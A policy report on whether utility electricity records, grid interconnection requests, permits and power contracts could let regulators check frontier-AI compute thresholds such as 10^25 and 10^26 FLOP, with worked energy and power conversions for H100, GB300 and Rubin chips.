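# Using Electricity Data to Enforce Compute Thresholds for Frontier AI

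## Compute thresholds and the case for checking them with electricity data

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule about artificial intelligence applies. Most thresholds count the arithmetic used in training, when a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large body of data. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training the largest models takes more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Union and California use compute thresholds to identify "frontier" models, the most advanced of their day, and several draft treaties use them to define what states would forbid.

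In nearly every case, the developer counts its own compute. But computing on this scale takes a lot of electricity, which utilities and grid operators already measure for billing and to keep the grid stable. Because the developer doesn't produce these records, a regulator could compare them with the developer's own figure. The value of this comparison depends on what regulators can infer about computing from electricity use.

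### Why regulators count operations

Regulators mostly care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that until the model exists. Compute is easier to regulate, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Outsiders can detect training because it needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips through export controls. Compute can also be measured as a number of operations, which makes it a workable proxy for capability.

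Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, rests on the fact that developers allocate computing well before they train a model. They can therefore know before training ends that the model will cross a threshold, while a regulator still has time to prepare.

A compute threshold is only a rough way to identify frontier models. According to Ansari, the compute used for these models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon stops marking the frontier.

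### Cumulative and capacity thresholds

A cumulative threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, applies to the total operations used to train a model. A capacity threshold applies to how fast a computing site can run, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s) or number of chips. A site running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. In practice, hardware runs well below its top speed during training, and at 40 percent of that speed the same job would take about 29 days.

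A site a tenth as fast could do the same work in ten times as long without exceeding a capacity threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. A cumulative threshold would catch that run, but it is harder to check. An inspector can in principle determine a site's capacity by counting its chips on one visit, while a running total depends on what the chips did over weeks or months. The difference matters to both the verifier (the regulator, inspector or treaty body) and the operator (the company or state body that runs the data centre).

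### The rules in December 2026

Europe has the lower of the two main thresholds now in force. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and classes it as posing systemic risk. Its developer then takes on extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and amend the threshold itself. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must supply the supporting information.

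California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

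Neither group has to publish the operation count. The transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. Each developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and if it decides that it has not, it files no figure that the state could check against other data.

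New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The final version also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, making it the third state to do so by the count in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

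Using outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26.

There is no binding compute threshold at the federal level. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on developers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and on companies hosting computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s and networking above 100 gigabits per second. Of these two thresholds, only the 10^26 figure outlived the order, which CSIS names as the reference point for most of the state bills. The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law all apply to cumulative compute rather than capacity.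 If enacted, a federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses would override state rules on AI model development for three years.

None of these rules uses grid data, as far as the statutes and lawyers' summaries of them show. In April 2026 Ansari compared the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify what companies claim. So far, California relies on companies to report the operation count accurately and has no independent technical means of checking it.

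There are some openings for verifying developers' compute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This would give the state a compute figure, but the figure would still come from the developer.

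### Power, energy and what happens between the meter and the chip

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. For large sites it is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is power added up over time, measured here in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 10 MW uses 240 MWh in a day. Ansari puts the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is 3.6 MWh, or an average draw of 150 kilowatts, a small fraction of what a large site draws today.

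The two electricity measures correspond closely to the two kinds of threshold: megawatts relate to how fast a site can compute, and megawatt-hours to how much it has computed. Neither converts directly into compute, because several factors affect how much computation a site gets from the electricity it uses.

Cooling uses some of a data center's electricity, and transformers and other electrical equipment lose some as heat. The power that the computing equipment draws is called IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the overhead as the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If a site with a PUE of 1.3 takes in 130 MWh, its computers use 100 MWh. The utility's meter records only the total, so a verifier needs the PUE, or a good estimate of it, to work out how much energy the computers used.

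Manufacturers quote a chip's peak speed, but chips run slower in practice because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. At 40 percent utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A waiting chip still draws power, so electricity use does not fall in proportion to the computing done, and two sites that use the same amount of electricity can do quite different amounts of computing.

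Because sites also hold different kinds of chips, analysts state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, or roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Converting a legal threshold into megawatts and megawatt-hours requires combining all of these quantities, and the uncertainty in each carries through to the result.

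### How electricity entered the proposals

The case for using electricity data developed in research on international agreements, where one state has little reason to accept another's figures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten ways to detect training runs or data centres that break agreed limits. One is energy monitoring, which the paper groups with satellite imagery, whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence as methods a state could use without the consent of the state it suspects. The paper suggests that the monitoring state could get grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices.

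Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring under a treaty depends on the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against a state that does not want to be monitored. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can request the data from the utility, if it has the legal power to do so. In this respect, the method suits a law like California's better than the adversarial setting in which Wasil and colleagues proposed it.

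They argue that anyone who can measure the energy reaching a data centre with reasonable accuracy should be able to reasonably approximate the operations performed there, and to judge from the rate whether the site exceeds its permitted size. They cite one earlier paper for converting energy to operations and give no margin of error. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that detecting smaller ones, or forbidden training runs, may need more precise monitoring.

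"Using Electricity Data to Enforce Compute Thresholds for Frontier AI" cites a precedent from economics. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and taken the gaps as a sign that the growth figures were too high. The analogy is fair but modest, since the comparison gave economists reason to doubt the reported figures but didn't give them firm replacements.

Power monitoring has since become common in treaty designs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five include it as a way to find sites that a state has not declared. Ansari rates it as usable today for coarse detection, but considers identifying AI workloads further off because that would require other signals alongside the power data.

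A treaty's compute threshold determines what monitoring would have to detect, and the proposed thresholds differ very widely. Four of the eight proposals specify numbers: *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. All four date from 2025. The table lists their thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

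| Proposal | Training: ban above | Training: licence or monitoring above | Capacity: ban above | Capacity: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not given | not given | not given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | not given | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

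Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The proposed training limits span a factor of 100,000, and electricity data are not equally useful across that range. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a 100-kilowatt site blends in with ordinary commercial customers, of which the United States has millions, so a utility's records could not single out a site at Scher's limit. At the other end, a site that kept to Miotti's cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. The capacity limit would therefore do much to keep training below the cumulative limit, and capacity is easier to check from outside.

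The numbers may also move, and in opposite directions. One proposal that Ansari cites would raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because frontier models keep getting bigger. Koopmanschap and Barten expect treaty thresholds to have to fall, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same dangerous capability with less computing. A rising threshold would leave electricity data with fewer and larger sites to pick out. A falling one would push the relevant sites into the crowd. (What a treaty body should do once it has found a violation is a separate problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave it open.)

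### What electricity might reveal

Verifying a compute threshold with electricity data involves three questions: whether a large site exists, how much it computed, and whether it was training a model. Each requires different data, and some are more likely to be answered than others.

Detecting a large site depends mainly on its power draw. A continuous draw of 10 MW is easy to see in a utility's records, but a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant can have the same draw. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of the load does not by itself identify a site as an AI facility. Power records therefore yield a list of candidates, which other evidence has to narrow. Most of the work of checking a capacity threshold would be finding the site and establishing its size.

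A site's total computation can be estimated from its energy use over a period, corrected for PUE, chip type and utilisation. But the laws set their thresholds for individual models, and even an exact site total would not show how much computation went into each one. A developer can train several models at one site while also serving customers from it, or spread the training of one model over several sites. Under California's rule, fine-tuning a model months later, perhaps somewhere else, also adds to that model's total. A site's total is still useful as an upper limit. If a site could have performed at most 5 × 10^25 operations in a year, no model trained entirely there within that year crossed 10^26. However, a site that performed 3 × 10^26 operations may have trained one model above the threshold, six models below it, or no models at all.

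To prove a breach of the cumulative thresholds that Europe and California have chosen, a verifier must also show that the computing was used for training and work out which model it trained. A data centre uses electricity to run finished models for customers too, and other heavy computing looks much the same on a bill. Ansari names climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as workloads that power monitoring cannot tell from AI training without further signals. A monthly energy total cannot separate training from these other uses. If electricity data can help at all, it is through changes in power from one second to the next, which must be measured much more finely than for billing and much closer to the machines.

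## Converting a compute threshold into megawatts and megawatt-hours

Before a verifier can use an electricity record, it needs to know roughly how much electricity a training run at the threshold would take. The sum is short:

site energy = (total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)) × server power per chip × PUE

The expression in the outer brackets gives the time a single chip would need to do all the work. Analysts usually state this in chip-hours: 1,000 chips running for one hour make 1,000 chip-hours. Multiplying by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server's power, gives the energy used by the computing equipment. Multiplying by PUE then accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Dividing the result by the length of the run gives the site's average power.

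The verifier can take the total FLOP from the law. If it knows which chips the site holds, it can take their peak speed and power ratings from the manufacturer's specifications. The operator measures PUE with its own meters, so the verifier has to ask for it or assume a typical value. Utilisation is the hardest input to get because it comes from the developer's training logs.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips

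NVIDIA advertises the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, twice the rate a training run can normally use. According to a footnote in the chip's datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the speed halves without it. To use sparsity, developers would have had to prune a model and retrain it. NVIDIA introduced the feature two chip generations before Blackwell, its 2025 line, and nobody used it, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). The rate without sparsity, called the dense rate, is 989 TFLOP/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. A verifier that used the advertised figure would therefore estimate only half the energy it should.

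The chip alone draws up to 700 watts. It normally shares a server with seven others, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the cloud company Spheron puts the draw of such a server at 10 to 10.5 kW. At 10.2 kW, each chip accounts for 1.275 kW. With 40 percent utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, the sum runs as follows:

- Each chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second.
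- 10^26 operations take 2.53 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.
- At 1.275 kW per chip, the servers use about 89.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 89,500 MWh.
- With a PUE of 1.2, the site uses about 107 GWh.

According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, so 107 GWh would supply about 10,000 households for a year.

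A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,500 chips and an average of 50 MW. Finishing in 30 days would take three times as many chips and about 149 MW, while spreading the run over a year would take 8,000 chips and 12 MW. The total energy is the same each time, so converting a cumulative threshold into megawatts requires specifying the length of the run. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take a tenth of the energy, about 10.7 GWh, which 3,250 chips would use in 90 days at an average of 5 MW.

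These figures are approximate because published estimates of power use per chip vary. The example implies 1.53 kW per H100 at the site's meter. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW. SemiAnalysis gives 1.37 kW "all-in", which on its page for a newer chip includes the host processor, network cards and a share of the cooling. Spheron's figure for a cluster of 1,000 H100s comes to 1.76 kW each. For 70 million chip-hours, these estimates give a range of 70 to 124 GWh.

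The spread is partly due to differences in what each source counts. Epoch AI uses the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 system, in which the server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips. Switches and management machines outside the server add 14 percent, and the building multiplies the result by 1.4, for a total of 2.44 times the power of the chips alone. The formula above omits the equipment outside the servers, and adding Epoch's 14 percent would raise 107 GWh to about 122. However, power ratings are maximums, and a server often draws less than its rating during a training run, which would lower the estimate.

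Epoch's building factor of 1.4 is also a PUE at peak load, calculated by averaging two estimates, 1.44 and 1.35. PUE normally means the annual average. A verifier should use the peak value when comparing megawatts with a site's highest demand, and the annual average when comparing megawatt-hours. The 1.2 in the example assumes an efficient site.

### A historical check

Meta's July 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, provides a test of the first half of the formula. Meta reported that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, the formula predicts 26.7 million GPU-hours, about 13 percent too few.

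Meta's chip-hours imply a utilisation of 35 percent, while Meta reported 38 to 43 percent while training was running. Time lost to failures and restarts probably explains some of the difference, since idle chips still add to the chip-hours. Using the power figures above, the site would have consumed about 47 GWh, compared with 41 GWh from the formula. Meta published no metered energy total for the run, so this check tests only the chip-hours, not the power and PUE terms.

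An error of 13 percent is tolerable, but the chip and number format were known for this run, and a verifier may not know either.

### Capacity thresholds and number formats

A capacity threshold is simpler to convert because it refers to how fast the chips could run, so utilisation doesn't matter. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that takes about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate, and a site holding them would draw about 155 MW.

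At 8 bits, however, an H100 runs at 1,979 TFLOP/s without sparsity, so half as many chips can reach 10^20 FLOP/s and the power needed falls to about 77 MW.

The format is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic less precise but lets the chip do more operations per second at about the same power, so developers have moved training towards shorter formats where the loss of precision does little harm to the model. The legal thresholds count operations without naming a format (California's covers "integer or floating-point operations"), so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one that uses twice the energy.

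A site therefore has no single capacity in FLOP/s. A 100 MW building full of H100s could perform about 6.5 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, which is below the order's trigger, or 1.3 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is above it. A capacity threshold that inspectors are to check by power or by counting chips should specify the number format in its definition.

### The same sum for the chips of late 2026

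Two newer NVIDIA systems show how much these figures have changed since the H100. The GB300 has 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in one rack, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists each chip at 2,500 TFLOP/s dense for 16-bit numbers, with an all-in draw of 2.12 kW. That draw already includes cooling, so multiplying it by PUE would count cooling twice. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours and 59 GWh. Finishing in 90 days would take 12,900 chips drawing 27 MW.

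Vera Rubin, the generation after it, is now in full production. According to NVIDIA, a 100 MW site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW per chip, and each chip reaches 4,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. On these figures, the threshold run takes 17 million chip-hours and 43 GWh, which is 8,000 chips drawing 20 MW for 90 days. At 8 bits the chip is more than four times as fast, and the run needs only 10 GWh and 4.6 MW.

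The headline specifications are misleading here too. NVIDIA lists a GB300 rack at 360,000 TFLOP/s for 16-bit work, or 5,000 per chip, which is double the dense rate, but it states Rubin's training speeds as dense. A verifier who compared the two pages would wrongly conclude that the older chip was faster at 16 bits.

Rubin's power is also less certain than its speed. NVIDIA assumes a site built to its own design and does not state whether the 100 MW includes cooling. The trade publication Hashrate Index puts a rack of 72 chips at 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per chip before the building's overhead. With a PUE of 1.2, the 16-bit run would take 55 to 67 GWh at that power, eliminating most or all of Rubin's advantage over the GB300 in that format. PUE might be lower at a purpose-built site, which could do without chillers because Rubin can run on coolant as warm as 45°C. But Ibarra and colleagues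 used the same PUE for Rubin as for older liquid-cooled chips, because most data centres have to accommodate several kinds of system.

Google trains on its own chips, and the figures the formula needs are harder to find for these. The TPU 8t reaches 12,600 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. To convert a threshold for this chip, a verifier would also need its power draw, which would probably have to come from Google.

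The table below varies one assumption at a time for the H100, then repeats the calculation for the newer chips at 40 percent utilisation. The Rubin rows use NVIDIA's 2.5 kW figure, which is assumed to include cooling.

| Chip and assumptions | Energy for 10^26 FLOP (GWh) | Average power for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (MW) | Power at a capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, PUE 1.2 | 107 | 50 | 155 |
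| H100, utilisation 30% | 143 | 66 | 155 |
| H100, utilisation 50% | 86 | 40 | 155 |
| H100, PUE 1.1 | 98 | 46 | 142 |
| H100, PUE 1.4 | 125 | 58 | 180 |
| H100, 8-bit | 54 | 25 | 77 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 59 | 27 | 85 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 29 | 14 | 42 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 10 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 10 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5 | 2.3 | 7 |

Utilisation and PUE, which only the operator knows well, change the energy by at most a third, while the choice of chip and number format changes it more than twentyfold. A verifier who can ask an operator only one question should therefore ask what hardware the site holds and which number format it trains in, since a rough estimate of PUE is enough.

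The 4-bit rows are best read as lower limits. They suppose that every operation in the run uses the short format and that utilisation stays at 40 percent, whereas a faster chip tends to spend more of its time waiting for data. Still, NVIDIA publishes a 4-bit speed for Rubin specifically for training, so it evidently expects customers to use it. (An operator can also change the energy it spends per operation, which matters more when a verifier works backwards from a meter reading to a FLOP total.)

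### How fast the power equivalent falls

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's speed per watt equals the number of operations it performs per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule and finds that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. The H100 figure covers only the chip, running at full speed. The whole site in the worked example performs about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule measured at the meter, less than a fifth as much.

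Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, the electricity needed to reach a fixed threshold falls by about 29 percent a year. A run that needs 50 MW today would need about 25 MW in two years, 9 MW in five and 5 MW in seven.

The chips in the table depart from this trend. Between the H100 and Rubin, which are about four years apart, efficiency rose by about 25 percent a year at 16 bits and about 50 percent a year at 8 bits, based on NVIDIA's power figure. Most of NVIDIA's recent gains have come in the short formats, so the power equivalent of a threshold will fall faster than the 40 percent trend implies if developers adopt those formats for training, and more slowly if they do not.

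Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for a single AI data centre's power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Combined with the efficiency trend, this growth shrinks the share of the largest site needed for a 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP about threefold each year. Ostrovsky expects the first phase of a new Meta data centre, with a capacity of 1.7 GW, to come online by early 2028. A run using all of that site's power would consume 107 GWh in less than three days. If the site were filled with Rubin chips working at 16 bits, such a run could perform 10^26 operations in about a day, which is too short to identify from a monthly bill.

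Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better hardware fits the same compute into smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Small facilities can already reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Doing so in 90 days takes 5 MW with H100s, about 2 MW with Rubin chips at 16 bits, and less than 0.5 MW with Rubin chips at 8 bits. Treaty proposals that cap computing capacity face the same problem. The cap of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* equals about 15 MW of H100s at 16 bits, or 1.4 MW of Rubin chips at 8 bits.

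A verifier that screens sites by power therefore has to choose which chips to base its cutoff on. If it uses H100s and sets the cutoff at 50 MW, it will miss a site with newer chips that could cross 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days on a tenth of the power. If it uses the best chips on sale, it will flag many sites whose older hardware could not come near the threshold. Either way, it has to revise the cutoff with every generation of chips.

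### Writing the threshold in megawatts

Legislators could avoid the conversion by stating the threshold in megawatts. The regulator and the operator would then not have to argue about utilisation, number formats or what counts as an operation. A developer would also know, when it applied for a grid connection, whether the planned site was covered.

US Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, partly takes this approach. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of the data centres. One part of its definition of an AI data centre covers sites with a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, if they also either use liquid cooling on their hardware or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server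 rack.

The extra conditions are meant to exclude paper mills and ordinary data centres, which a megawatt threshold alone would cover. AI hardware draws unusually high power per rack. Two H100 servers in one rack exceed 20 kW, and a Rubin rack draws roughly ten times that. The definition also counts adjacent or connected sites under common control as one site, so a company could not stay below 20 MW by dividing a campus among several legal entities.

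The bill could also cover sites below 20 MW, because the other branch of its definition includes any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. The 20 MW figure determines which buildings a company may construct or upgrade. It does not restrict training, so a company could keep training models of any size at an existing 500 MW site.

In March, Portuondo and Davidson judged the bill unlikely to advance in the current Congress (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion bill in the House on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A New York state bill, S.9144, uses the same 20 MW figure and would pause new data centres above it for three years. These proposals all concern construction, and none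 replaces a training threshold such as California's with one in megawatts.

A 20 MW site can perform more computation with each generation of chips. Over 90 days at 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, it could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations on H100s, 7 × 10^25 on GB300 chips and 10^26 on Rubin chips. Rubin chips working at 8 bits could perform more than 4 × 10^26. A fixed threshold in megawatts therefore lets more computing escape as chips improve, whereas a fixed threshold in FLOP can be reached by smaller and smaller sites. Better algorithms make the problem with a megawatt threshold worse.

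A legislature could offset gains in hardware efficiency by lowering the megawatt threshold on a schedule. If efficiency improves at Epoch's rate of 40 percent a year, keeping the permitted compute constant would mean lowering a 20 MW threshold to about 14 MW after one year and 10 MW after two. Most builders would probably object to a limit that fell by half while their site was under construction, so a regulator would do better to apply each year's threshold only to new sites.

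Even an indexed megawatt threshold would apply only to a site's capacity, not to how long the site runs or which models it trains. In California or Europe, a megawatt threshold is therefore better suited to deciding which sites must report or admit an inspector than which models the law covers. Twenty megawatts would be a defensible trigger for reporting or inspection today, at least for 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, but it would already be too high for developers who train at 8 bits.

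## Finding large sites through grid applications, power contracts and permits

A cutoff in megawatts is only useful if the verifier can find the sites above it. Large sites leave records before they draw any power, because the developer needs permits to build and to run backup generators, as well as a connection to the grid. The table lists the main records in the United States in their usual order, although developers often seek several approvals at once.

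| Record | Who holds it | What it states | When it appears | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use and building permits | City or county | Location, floor area, applicant | Before construction | Usually |
| Air permits | State or local air agency | Number, size and fuel of generators | Before the generators go in | Usually |
| Interconnection request | Local utility and grid operator | Megawatts, location, start date | Months to years before the site needs power | Mostly as regional totals |
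| Utility service agreement | Utility and customer | Customer, contracted megawatts, ramp-up schedule, payments | After the grid study | Only if filed with a regulator |
| Power purchase agreement (PPA) | Buyer and generator | Power plant, its output, price, length of contract | At any time | Often announced, seldom in full |
| Energisation | Utility | Date the connection goes live | When the site first takes power | Rarely |

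Land-use files show where a building will stand, but its floor area is a poor guide to its power demand. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a 10 MW computing site can fit into about 2,000 square metres, which is smaller than many supermarkets. The applicant may also be a property company whose tenant does not appear in the file.

Air permits give a better idea of a site's power demand because data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and the permit lists each one. Forty generators of 2.5 MW each could power a site of up to 100 MW. Demand is lower than that if some generators are spares. It could also be higher, since a developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy and may leave some chips without backup power. A verifier should treat the generator total as a reason to look at a site, and take the demand figure from its grid application.

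### Interconnection requests

An interconnection request is an application to connect a new large load or power plant to the grid. It is usually the first record that directly includes a site's power demand, but it may not name the data centre. The local utility often asks the grid operator for transmission service on its customer's behalf, so a verifier may have to ask the utility who the customer is.

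The United States is rewriting its rules for these requests. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones. One is PJM Interconnection, the country's largest, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. FERC's order to PJM (2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes sites that share a connection with a power plant, and separate rules cover those sites.

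The 90-day, 10^26 FLOP run calculated earlier needs about 50 MW on H100s and much less on newer chips, so a site could cross California's threshold without counting as a large load. Some parties had asked FERC to consider 20 MW. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, already uses a lower cutoff of 10 MW for sites connecting at 69 kilovolts or less. Its cutoff for other sites is 50 MW.

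Under FERC's order, PJM would publish the total large load proposed in each transmission zone, along with the grid upgrades needed for each request and their estimated cost. Ohio's consumer advocate had asked for more disclosure, arguing that the public and state regulators have a right to know who is applying. A regulator with the power to demand records could still get the names from PJM or the utilities. A researcher or a foreign government would have to work from the published figures, though an expensive new substation listed for a single request might point to a large site.

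All of this is provisional, because the order's findings are preliminary and the proposals that the six operators had filed by the start of December were still pending, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ in ways that affect a verifier. New York's operator, for instance, would count commercial or industrial sites as one load if they are within two miles and two electrical buses (connection points on the grid) of each other. A developer there could not stay under 50 MW by putting up two 30 MW buildings on neighbouring plots.

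### Speculative and duplicate requests

Many grid applications never lead to a data centre. Some developers apply before they have a tenant or financing, and some apply in several places for one project and build wherever they can get power first. A company that wants one 200 MW site and applies to four utilities adds 800 MW to the queues. Grid operators then plan for demand that will not arrive, and other customers may pay for the unneeded equipment.

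Duplicate applications are a smaller problem for a verifier than for a grid operator, because they waste an analyst's time but do not hide real sites. But because of them, the total power requested in the queue is not a useful estimate of future computing capacity.

To discourage such requests, FERC suggests a non-refundable application fee, financial commitments that grow as a project moves through its studies, and disclosure of any substantially similar request pending for the same customer. Under SPP's rules, for example, which FERC accepted in January 2026, the basic study requires a non-refundable $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. A more detailed electrical study adds $200,000, and the local transmission owner can ask for another $25,000. FERC concluded that the deposits would discourage speculation. They probably do deter applicants without financial backing, but $335,000 in total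 is very little to a company planning to fill a 100 MW building with AI chips.

Texas has addressed duplicate requests by statute. Most of the state has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and wholesale sales within it fall outside FERC's authority. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. The customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It must also disclose its on-site backup generation, show that it controls the land and pay at least $100,000 towards the study of its request. In March 2026 ERCOT proposed a disclosure requirement for the first batch of projects in its new study process, which FERC cites as similar to the requirement it is considering for PJM.

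These disclosures help a verifier by linking applications that would otherwise look unrelated. However, customers disclose to their utility rather than to the public, and the Texas requirement does not cover applications in Oklahoma. The law's 75 MW threshold is also higher than the 50 MW that FERC suggests.

### Service agreements and large-load tariffs

Once the studies are done, the customer signs an agreement with the utility. The agreement is more reliable than the request because the customer is now committing money to a stated number of megawatts. It usually includes a schedule for ramping up to full demand.

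Most of these agreements are confidential, but some become public through FERC. In its June order, the commission found that a large customer's agreement to guarantee payments towards transmission costs should be filed with it. Several utilities, including Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and PECO in Pennsylvania, had already filed such agreements. Disputes reveal others, though they can't be relied on for a complete list. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, August 2026) describes FERC filings in which Microsoft objected to the terms for its planned data centres in Wisconsin, and a developer accused Commonwealth Edison of blocking a project in Illinois.

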